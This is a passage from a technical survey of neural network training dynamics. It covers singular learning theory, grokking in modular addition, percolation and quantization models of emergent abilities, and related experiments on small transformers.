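and the leading term of the query-key matrices grows with $\eta^4$. The table $B$ records which tokens directly follow which:

$$B_{ij} = \Pr(i)\left(\Pr(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The table $\Phi$ records which tokens tend to occur anywhere earlier in the context. It links "fish" to "pond", for example, even if other words come between them.

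With $\eta = 0.001$ and $k = 10$, the factor is 0.01 for the output matrix, 0.000045 for the value matrices, and about $10^{-9}$ for the query-key matrices. These factors multiply different tables, so they don't give the exact relative sizes, but the order is clear. The model's predictions first reflect pair frequencies, then associations with earlier words, while attention stays nearly uniform. In Bietti and colleagues' analysis of how induction heads form, the output matrix also learns first.

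For a context of 1,024 tokens, the proof covers at most the first 20 steps of training, although each step uses the whole dataset. Im and colleagues report that the formulas matched the weights of a trained transformer even beyond this early phase. The formulas explain why the model learns pair statistics first. They cannot describe how two layers later divide the work of copying, because all the layers learn the same thing in this approximation.

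Rende and colleagues studied training further in a simplified model, whose attention weights depend on position but not on the tokens. They trained three layers on artificial data with four-token interactions. The loss plateaued first at the level of the best solution that uses only pairs of tokens, then at the level of the best one that uses triples. The layers changed in reverse order, starting with the last. A calculation for a two-layer version explains this order. When all weights are zero, the last layer has a nonzero gradient because it also receives the input directly, but the first layer's gradient is zero. This resembles the linear network, where a weight can grow only if the weight it multiplies isn't zero.

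### Simple solutions first

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains the order differently. It describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every possible setting of the parameters a probability and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. A region of parameter space can have a high probability because its best point has a low loss, or because a large part of the region is almost as good as that point.

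The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly this nearly-as-good part shrinks when the standard becomes stricter. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the parameter settings near a minimum $w^*$ whose expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

A few examples with two parameters show what $\lambda$ captures.

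| Loss above the minimum | Size of the low-loss region | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | disc with an area proportional to $\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ ($w_2$ has no effect) | strip with a width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | area proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2\,w_2^4$ | area roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |

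When the loss around a minimum is shaped like an ordinary bowl in $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Unused parameters add nothing to $\lambda$, and parameters whose small changes barely affect the loss add less than the others. Multiplying the loss by a constant makes the bowl steeper but leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, so $\lambda$ does not measure how wide or flat a minimum is. In a transformer, an attention head whose value vectors are all zero has no effect on the output, whatever its queries and keys are. A head's parameters therefore add little to $\lambda$ before the head starts working.

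After $n$ examples, a setting whose average loss is higher by $\varepsilon$ has a probability that is lower by a factor of $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. Only settings within about $1/n$ of the minimum matter, and their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. If the loss at the minimum is $L$ nats per example, the probability of the whole region is roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

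$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

and the region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. As in the compression bounds, a solution pays for its complexity, but here the payment depends on the shape of the loss instead of the length of a description.

Suppose that a simple solution has $\lambda = 50$, and a more complex one has $\lambda = 200$ and a loss that is 0.05 nats lower. The complex one wins when

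$$0.05\,n > 150 \ln n,$$

which happens at about 31,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, its lower loss is worth 500 nats, but its extra complexity costs about 1,380. With 100,000 examples, it gains 5,000 nats and pays about 1,730.

The switch is abrupt because the free energy is a logarithm of a probability. In this case, the simple solution is about 8,000 times as probable as the complex one 200 training examples before the crossover, and the ratio is reversed 200 examples after it. The theory can therefore explain both the order of learning and the abruptness of the switch. A table of pair frequencies would be favoured first if it reduced the loss a lot relative to its complexity, and a copying circuit would replace it later.

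### Estimating the complexity of a trained network

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, a program takes many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss, a pull back towards $w^*$ and random noise. If the low-loss region is large, the noise seldom raises the loss much. The estimate is

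$$\hat\lambda = N\left(\text{average loss of the samples} - \text{loss at } w^*\right),$$

where $N$ is an effective number of examples that sets how strongly the loss holds back the noise. In an ordinary bowl, each parameter adds $1/(2N)$ to the average loss, so with $d$ parameters the estimate is $d/2$, as it should be.

Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 separate walks of 200 steps for each saved copy of their language model, with $N$ about 21.7. An average increase of 2 nats would give an estimate of about 43 for $\lambda$. The calculations for one training run took around 200 hours on a single graphics processor. The theory defines $\lambda$ only at a minimum, which a half-trained network has not reached. A strong pull towards the starting weights still gave stable estimates, but differences between saved copies are probably more meaningful than the values themselves.

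Researchers can use the estimates to detect a stage before they know what the model is learning, even when the loss curve shows nothing unusual. In the number problems, measures of curvature did not show the same clear boundaries. In 2025, Wang and colleagues extended the method to single parts of a network and to different kinds of data, which shows in more detail how attention heads specialise. This work makes $\lambda$ more useful for detecting stages, but it is harder to explain why a change happened when it did.

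### Can either theory explain a transformer?

The main weakness of the linear theory is that it does not include attention. An induction head attends to positions based on their content, which the strength of a fixed pattern between inputs and outputs does not capture.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues reduced the training of multi-head attention to equations for single numbers. They found many points where training can come to rest, each corresponding to learning one direction in the correlations of the data. This resembles the stepwise learning of a linear network, but the study covers only simplified models that learn from examples in their context, and it doesn't yet explain the whole sequence from token frequencies to copying.

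Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs all solutions at once. Gradient descent instead follows one path from one starting point and can take a long time to find a good solution. In the free energy formula, $n$ is the number of examples, not the number of training steps. The two are related when every step uses new text, but the formula still doesn't predict at which step a network will change. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an enthusiastic online introduction to the theory, names the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as its author's biggest source of doubt.

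There is some evidence that the theory is relevant anyway. Hoogland and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues of small autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their input. Both Bayesian learning and gradient descent made rapid transitions between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated $\lambda$ changed at the same time. In language models, changes in $\lambda$ have so far only been shown to coincide with changes in ability. A linear network also becomes more complex with every pattern it learns, so a rise in $\lambda$ at each stage does not favour one theory over the other.

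A fall in $\lambda$ is more informative. Hoogland and colleagues found one in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while previous-token heads were forming. The linear theory doesn't allow for a fall, because its networks only add patterns. In singular learning theory, a network could lower its free energy by becoming simpler at the same loss, but $\lambda$ rises in the usual account of stages. In the number problems, $\lambda$ fell over a much longer period, while many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. That may explain part of the fall there, but the cause in the language model is unknown.

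Experiments on grammar are another problem for purely Bayesian explanations. Ahuja and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis to argue that transformers favour the structural rule for English questions because it is simpler than the word-order rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* objects that this does not explain why models learn the structural rule later, or why runs on the same data end with different rules. If the two rules had nearly equal free energy, that could explain some of the variation between runs, but not why models are late to learn a rule that is simpler and also fits the data.

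Changing the starting weights would help to separate the theories. In the linear network, raising $a_0$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ halves the time before a pattern of strength 1 appears, from $6.9\tau$ to $3.5\tau$. The free energy has no term for the starting point. If an ability in a transformer appeared much earlier with larger starting weights, although the data and the final solution were the same, the delay would come from gradient descent rather than Bayesian preference. Existing results on optimisers also suggest that gradient descent affects the order. A Bayesian learner has no optimiser, so its order of learning cannot depend on one. But *Data Distribution as a Lever* reports that a variant of gradient descent that looks for regions where small changes to the parameters do little harm learns the different directions in the data more evenly.

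A more direct test would use artificial text with two rules that correlate equally with the correct output and lower the loss by the same amount, but need solutions with different values of $\lambda$. Singular learning theory predicts that the model learns the simpler rule first, and that more data can lead it to learn the complex one. The linear theory predicts that the model learns both at about the same time if their signals pass through the same number of layers. Researchers would have to vary the number of different training examples separately from the number of steps, because only the Bayesian account gives the number of examples its own role.

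## Modular addition: memorisation first, generalisation later

When most of a language model's training text is new, its loss on unseen text falls along with its training loss. But a small transformer that sees the same few thousand sums over and over may get them all right early on, fail on nearly all other sums for most of the run, and then learn to solve those too. Researchers call this delayed, sharp rise in test accuracy grokking.

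### The task and the discovery

Modular addition is addition on a clock with $p$ hours, numbered from 0. Counting starts again at 0 after $p-1$, so $5 + 4 = 2$ when $p = 7$. As a language, it consists of three-token prompts such as "5 4 =", each followed by one right answer. The numbers are arbitrary symbols to the model, and nothing in a single prompt shows that 5 comes after 4. There are only $p^2$ possible sums, so researchers can train on some of them and test on the rest.

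Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the effect in *Grokking* for several tasks of this kind, using two-block transformers with about 400,000 non-embedding parameters. In their best-known example, a model learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible equations. (Leaving out 0, this is subtraction modulo 96 with the numbers renamed.) Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other equations hardly rose above chance, about 1%, until step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. By then the model had seen each training equation roughly 110,000 times.

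The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. When the training set contained 25–30% of the equations for combining permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. On some tasks, the models never generalised. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, they only memorised, even with 95% of the equations.

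### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a transformer has learned by the end of such a run. They trained their main model, a one-block transformer, on 30% of the 12,769 sums for $p = 113$. It grokked after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

The model places the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ gets the angle $\alpha = 2\pi k a/p$, and $b$ gets $\beta = 2\pi k b/p$. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each angle. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two numbers with the identities

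$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Finally, the output matrices give each possible answer $c$, with its own angle $\gamma = 2\pi k c/p$, the score

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma,$$

which is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$.

For the sum 5 + 4 with $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, one step around the circle is 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The network finds this position using cosines and sines instead of the angles themselves. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The first identity gives $(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) = -0.22$, the cosine of 102.9°. The first row of the table shows the resulting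 scores, and the next two rows repeat the calculation for other frequencies.

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k=3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38. With $p = 113$ the lead would shrink to 0.0015, because a neighbouring number has almost the same angle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a higher frequency has a sharper peak but also near-peaks elsewhere. With $k = 2$, for example, the highest-scoring wrong answers are about halfway round the circle. Adding several waves solves the problem because they all peak at the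 right answer but have near-peaks at different wrong ones.

The main model relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five waves had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except them lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the feed-forward layer that carry the five cosines and sines raised the loss to 5.27 nats, higher than guessing would give. These experiments provide causal evidence, unlike the probes that found syntax trees in grammar-trained models, and leave little doubt about what this network computes.

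Other networks may use a different algorithm for the same task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found one, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm described here. Some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel.

### What improved before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier copies of the model using two measurements. The restricted loss, calculated with only the five key frequencies left in the output, shows how well the unfinished algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss, calculated on the training sums with those frequencies removed, shows how well the model can do from memory.

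| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | – |
| 1,400–9,400 | rises | begins to fall | high | falls |
| 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly | falls sharply |

In the first stage, the model memorises the training sums. In the second, it builds the trigonometric circuit and relies on it more and more for the training sums, though this is not visible in its accuracy. Test loss drops only in the last stage, when the memorised part disappears. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised part as adding noise that hampers the general algorithm until then. The model gets a new sum right only if the circuit gives the correct answer a lead larger than this noise. Accuracy can therefore jump even when the lead grows and the noise shrinks steadily.

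These measurements explain the jump in retrospect. The researchers had to know the final frequencies before they could compute either loss, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would happen. The measurements also do not explain why the network builds a second solution when the first already fits the training data.

### Smaller weights

One explanation is that the general circuit needs smaller weights. Weight decay adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, so training favours solutions that achieve the same scores with less total weight. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes two competing circuits, a memorising circuit that the network learns quickly and a general circuit that it learns slowly but that uses weight more efficiently.

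A simple version of the argument shows why one circuit should replace the other completely. Suppose each circuit multiplies a weight $u$ in one layer by a weight $v$ in the next and adds $uv$ to the right answer's score. The cheapest way to get a given product is $u = v$, which costs $u^2 + v^2 = 2uv$, so the penalty grows in proportion to the score. If one unit of score costs $c_m$ from the memorising circuit and $c_g$ from the general one, the total cost is

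$$c_m s_m + c_g s_g, \qquad s_m + s_g = s.$$

At the minimum, all of the score $s$ comes from the circuit with the smaller $c$. Memorising takes separate weights for each example, so $c_m$ grows with the training set, while $c_g$, the value for the general circuit, stays about the same. If each stored example adds 0.01 to $c_m$ and $c_g$ is 20, then $c_g$ is smaller once there are more than 2,000 examples.

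This explanation predicts that a network that has generalised should go back to memorising if it is trained further on too small a dataset. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. The weights in Nanda and colleagues' model also fit the explanation. Weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that no longer helped to lower the loss would halve in about 700 steps. The memorising weights can persist only while the model needs them to get the training sums right, and they disappear once the general circuit does this instead. With less weight decay the model took much longer to grok, and without any regularisation it did not grok within 40,000 epochs.

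But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step run on division used none. They trained for far longer, and on random batches instead of the whole training set. Random batches add noise, which may also favour generalisation. They did find weight decay very helpful, and on the permutation task it more than halved the data the model needed.

### From fixed features to learned ones

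Another explanation, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that grokking is a transition from "lazy" to "rich" learning. In lazy learning, a wide network with random initial weights can fit its training data by adjusting mainly the output layer, much like a kernel method with fixed features. In modular addition, random features contain no information about which numbers are neighbours, so fitting some sums this way barely helps the network predict the others. It generalises only after rich learning changes the features. According to *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Kumar and colleagues showed that the scale of the network's output, the dataset size and the fit between the initial features and the task can all delay feature learning.

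Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, developed this idea into a theory of which features emerge and how much data they require. It covers networks with one hidden layer, no attention and a squared-error loss. Let $F$ be the matrix of hidden activations, with one row for each training sum, $V$ the output weights and $Y$ the correct answers. The hidden layer receives the signal

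$$G = (Y - FV)\,V^\top,$$

leaving aside a correction that subtracts averages. At first $V$ is random, so the signal is mostly noise. The output layer then learns to fit the training sums, the error $Y - FV$ shrinks, and without weight decay the signal can vanish. Weight decay of strength $\eta$ keeps the output layer from fitting perfectly. In a wide network, what remains is approximately

$$G \propto \eta\, Y Y^\top F.$$

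The matrix $YY^\top$ has a 1 wherever two training sums have the same answer. The signal therefore pushes each hidden unit to respond to a sum the way it already responds to other sums with that answer. Weight decay acts here as the learning rate for features, which explains why the delay is longer when weight decay is weaker. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) also attributes feature learning to weight decay.

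In the next stage of Tian's theory, each hidden unit learns independently by climbing an "energy" landscape,

$$\mathcal E(w) = \tfrac12\left\|Y^\top \sigma(Xw)\right\|^2,$$

where $X$ contains the inputs, $w$ the unit's weights and $\sigma$ the activation function, and $Y$ has its averages removed. The energy is high when the unit responds strongly to sums with some answers and weakly to sums with others. For addition modulo an odd number $M$ and $\sigma(x) = x^2$, Tian proves that every peak of this landscape is a wave with a single frequency. The theory thus arrives at the same kind of feature that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. About $2M$ hidden units are enough to compute all the answers (in a version with complex-valued weights), whereas storing each sum in its own unit would take $M^2$. For $M = 113$, that is 224 units compared with 12,769. In the last stage the units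 interact. Those with similar features push each other apart, and the signal concentrates on frequencies that no unit has learned yet.

These results assume that the network trains on all $M^2$ sums. If it trains on a random subset, the peaks survive with high probability when the subset contains at least a constant times $M \log M$ sums. The required share of all sums is proportional to $(\log M)/M$, so it should fall by a factor of about 3.6 between $M = 23$ and $M = 127$. In Tian's experiments, the boundary between memorising and generalising followed this pattern closely. The theorem does not specify the constant, but one experiment gives a sense of its size. With 20% of the sums for $M = 127$, which is about five times $M \ln M$, networks with a small learning rate generalised and networks with a large one memorised.

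When trained on 40% of the sums with $M = 71$, Tian's networks grokked with a little weight decay but not without it. Tian considers weight decay sufficient for grokking but not necessary. The hidden layer also receives a useful signal early on, before the output layer has finished fitting. If the output layer learns slowly enough, or the learning rate is large enough, the features may change enough in that time for the network to grok. This could explain why some runs without weight decay grokked and others did not. However, Tian does not calculate how long any stage lasts, so the theory explains what the network eventually learns better than when it learns it.

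### Margins and rounding errors

A network's margin on a training example is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. Once all the training answers are right, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, so theorists compare margins at a fixed weight size. In many models, gradient descent slowly moves towards the solution with the largest such margin. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that the trigonometric solution maximises the margin, which is a reason to expect training to favour it over memorised sums even without weight decay.

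The margin explains the details of the transformer's solution less well. With the total strength of the waves fixed at 1 and $p = 7$, a single wave gives a margin of 0.38, and three equal waves give 1.17. For $p = 113$, the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' model would give about 0.48 with equal weights, and all 56 possible frequencies would give 1.01. Total strength is only a rough substitute for weight size, but the gap is large. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also reports that one-layer networks without attention learned all the frequencies, while one-layer transformers learned far fewer. Either something else limits the number of waves in transformers, or training stops well before it reaches the largest margin.

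Rounding errors may explain why some networks never leave the memorising solution. Training usually uses numbers accurate to about seven digits. If the right answer's score leads by 17, the softmax divides 1 by $1 + e^{-17}$, and the computer rounds the result to exactly 1. The loss is then zero, and so is the correction to the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues argued in 2025 that such errors stall learning in networks without regularisation. Tian reports that they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly, which kept the gradient from falling to zero. Tian interprets the change as slowing memorisation, which gives the features time to develop. Under either explanation, weight decay would help partly because it stops the scores from growing so large. But Power and colleagues' long run shows that a network can generalise with an ordinary softmax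 and no weight decay.

### When memorising is slower

Memorisation does not always come first. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured how long each took to generalise, and how long each took to memorise random answers with the same amount of information. Small models took longer to memorise than to generalise, and they learned the training and test equations together, even when they had ample capacity to store the training set. Larger models memorised much faster, and a consistent delay between learning the training equations and learning the test equations appeared near the size at which the two times were equal. Across ten values of $p$, the delay began at sizes about a third smaller than that size.

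Fitted curves for the two times also predicted that no model size would show a consistent delay for $p$ above about 168. This was only roughly right, because some sizes still showed one at $p = 173$, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes tested did at 193, 197 or 199. These results support the view of grokking as a race between two ways of fitting the data. They also show that grokking is a poor general model of learning, since the delay disappears when the network is small or the dataset is large.

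### Looking for the delay in language pretraining

Transformers can also generalise late on language-like data that they see many times, for example when learning the structural rule for English questions or answering two-step questions about invented facts. Pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large text collection, is different because the model sees most passages only once or a few times. It has no small training set that it can fit perfectly while the test loss stays high, so researchers have had to redefine grokking before looking for it.

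Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained in nearly a single pass over its text. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they gave each checkpoint some extra training in following instructions, then tested it on mathematics, programming and two kinds of factual or common-sense questions. When they matched groups of training passages with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions often rose after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages that the model learned later. They found no point at which the model as a whole switched from memorising to generalising.

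This is weak evidence for grokking. A passage can have a low loss because it is predictable, so under this definition the model can "memorise" a passage it has not yet seen, as Li and colleagues point out. In the original experiments, low loss on an unseen example would have counted as generalisation. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that the extra training makes it unclear whether the delays came from pretraining.

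Muckatira and colleagues designed a test closer to the original one. They trained models with 35 million, 60 million and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they checked whether the models scored grammatical sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" higher than ungrammatical ones such as "Raymond is selling this sketches". They separated the test items by whether the decisive phrase, in either its right or wrong form, occurred word for word in the training text. The 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy first on items with phrases from the training text, and took 100 to 900 steps longer on the others, depending on the grammatical rule and the random seed. Randomly chosen groups of the same sizes did not show such delays.

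These results suggest that the models could apply a grammatical rule to familiar phrases before they could apply it to new ones. However, the comparison does not isolate memorisation. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which a model learns sooner anyway, and the random groups do not control for this. A phrase also counted as familiar even if it first appeared late in the 2,000 steps, after accuracy had already risen. The researchers looked only at the 6 of the benchmark's 67 sets of sentences for which a delay would be measurable, and five of these showed a delay.

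Even if familiarity caused the whole delay, the delay would be far shorter than in Power and colleagues' example, where generalisation took about a thousand times as many steps as memorisation. The models' preference for the grammatical sentences also grew gradually for most of the rules. In a third study, which Muckatira and colleagues mention, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue that language models learn to copy from context in a grokking-like way as induction heads form. The improvement is sudden, as in grokking, but induction heads form after a plateau even when every training sequence is new, so this kind of delay does not require the model to memorise anything first.

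## Abilities that appear at a threshold of data or scale

Abilities can appear abruptly once a model has seen enough text or is large enough, even without repeated training data. Some theories treat such a threshold as a property of the data, and others as one of many small jumps hidden in a smooth loss curve. Sceptics argue that many of the jumps result from the way abilities are scored.

### A language of entities and properties

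In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which a context-free grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech and "type constraints" fix which words can go together. In an English equivalent, "man" could go with "tall" and "walk", but "telephone" could not go with "walk".

The main version of the language has 900 entities and 18,000 descriptive properties, divided equally into ten classes. Every property in a class is valid for every entity in that class, but the training sentences pair each entity with only 15% of the properties in its class.

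In 80% of the training examples, the task was to write a valid sentence. In another 10%, it was to put scrambled words in order, and in the last 10%, it was to build a sentence around given words. The transformer had two blocks of width 128, with two attention heads each, and was trained on 128 new sentences at every step.

The model began to write grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, just as its grammar reached its best level, its accuracy at matching verbs with subjects and objects jumped from almost zero to almost perfect. Shortly afterwards, it improved at unscrambling sentences and at building sentences from given words, mainly when the sentences required only grammar and suitable verbs.

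The model took much longer to learn descriptive properties. Until about step 10,000, it gave an entity a valid property only slightly more often than the 10% expected from choosing among ten classes at random. Accuracy then suddenly began to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, but reached only 30–35%.

Lubana and colleagues estimate that a model relying on memorised pairs would be about 15% accurate at step 10,000. Their formula gives 25% for a model that has memorised every pair in the training data, so an accuracy of 30–35% suggests generalisation. However, a model generating its own sentences could use only pairs it has seen in training. A better test is to measure its loss on sentences with randomly chosen valid pairs, most of which are new to it. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the loss on such sentences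 was very slightly higher than on sentences with training pairs. The loss on grammatical sentences that broke the type constraints rose sharply once the model had learned those constraints.

### How isolated pairs join up

Lubana and colleagues explain the late ability with percolation theory, which describes how local connections combine into large clusters. Each entity and each property can be drawn as a dot, with a line between two dots once that pair has appeared in training. If the training text includes "the man is tall", "the woman is tall" and "the woman is calm", a path leads from "man" through "tall" and "woman" to "calm". The model then has some evidence that a man can be calm, although that pair has never appeared in training.

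Early in training, the lines form isolated pairs and small clusters. As more lines appear, the clusters merge, and at a critical density one of them starts to absorb a large share of the dots. To find this density, suppose that a class has $E$ entities and $K$ properties, and that each possible pair has a line with probability $p$. A line from an entity leads to a property, which has lines to about $pE$ other entities. Each of these has lines to about $pK$ other properties. One line therefore leads to about $p^2EK$ new ones two steps further on. If this number is below 1, the chains die out. If it is above 1, they keep growing until they connect much of the class. The threshold is therefore

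$$p_c^2\,EK = 1, \qquad p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}, \qquad \text{number of lines} = p_c\,EK = \sqrt{EK}.$$

With 90 entities and 1,800 properties per class, the large cluster begins to form when the model has seen about 400 of the 162,000 possible entity-property pairs. Just above the threshold, the cluster's share of the dots grows in proportion to $p - p_c$. When plotted, this share bends sharply at the threshold but doesn't jump, much like the model's accuracy on descriptive properties.

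### Predicted and measured shifts

If the number of entities stays the same and each step adds the same number of new entity-property pairs, the transition should come at a step proportional to $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues varied $K$ from 14,800 to 38,800, so the transition should take 1.6 times as many steps at the largest value as at the smallest. As predicted, varying $K$ did not change the learning of grammar and verbs.

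For descriptive properties in freely written sentences, the transition points lined up by eye when the researchers divided the number of steps by $\sqrt K$. According to the 2024 version, exponents between 0.5 and 1 gave the best overall match for one of the measures, although 0.5 aligned the transition points better. For unscrambling, the exponent was about 1.5, so the same increase in properties delayed the ability by a factor of 4.2. When the researchers doubled the number of entities to 1,800, the best exponent for unscrambling rose to 2. The theory explains neither value, but Lubana and colleagues suggest that the model needs extra time to learn the unscrambling procedure itself.

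The theory correctly predicts the exponent of 0.5, but it has trouble predicting where the threshold lies. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so the model sees 32 of them per step. If seeing a pair once were enough to create a line, the ten classes would reach their combined threshold of about 4,000 lines after 130 steps, not 10,000. If the model must instead see a pair four times, as Lubana and colleagues assume in their estimate for memorisation, the threshold moves to about step 7,300. This is much closer, but the predicted exponent rises to about 0.85. The simple theory can therefore match the time of the transition or its shift, but not both. Percolation may still be the right general picture if the rule for when the model can use a connection is more complicated.

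### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth loss curve. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequency of the $k$-th skill follows a power law:

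$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_n$ is the loss after the model has learned $n$ skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss falls with model size with an exponent of $\alpha$. If every skill requires the same number of relevant examples, the exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. This is the same calculation as in Hutter's theory of a learner that memorises, with skills in place of stored items.

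For example, let $\alpha = 1$, so that the second skill is useful a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often. Suppose that a missing skill adds 1 bit to the loss whenever a text requires it, and that the model learns a skill after 100 relevant examples.

| Skills learned | Training examples | Excess loss (bits) | Drop in loss from the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
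| 2 | 660 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2,600 | 0.13 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 10,500 | 0.071 | 0.0095 |
| 16 | 42,000 | 0.037 | 0.0024 |

Each row has about four times as many examples as the one above. From one row to the next, the loss falls by 39% at first and then by amounts that approach 50%, as it should under a power law with an exponent of 1/2. The sixteenth skill appears as suddenly as the first, but its effect on the loss curve is almost too small to see.

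Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 parity problems whose frequencies followed a power law. For each problem, the network had to compute the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100. The networks learned different problems at different times, each after a plateau, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that many separate improvements can add up to a smooth loss curve, but the data were designed to have the distinct tasks and power-law frequencies that this explanation assumes.

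The evidence from ordinary text is mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that the tokens that improved at several sizes depend on many skills, just as some traits depend on many genes. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both abrupt and gradual improvements fit it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

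The theory also assumes abrupt learning without explaining it. The smooth curve is not strong evidence for separate skills, because the horizon theory predicts a similar curve from the statistics of the text.

### Competence on combinations of skills

In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed another theory based on skills. They argued that a falling loss implies that a model is getting better at combining skills, including in combinations that never occurred in training.

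In a simplified calculation, a model that misapplies each skill 1% of the time fails on about 4% of texts that require four skills. If further training halves the error rate for each skill, the model fails on about 4% of texts that require eight. With 1,000 skills there are more than $10^{19}$ combinations of eight, far more than any training text could contain, so the model would have to handle most of them without having seen an example.

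Arora and Goyal assume that texts combine skills at random. Under this assumption, errors cannot be concentrated in particular combinations, so a lower average loss means fewer errors on nearly all of them. They also assume that the loss tracks a model's errors on questions about the text.

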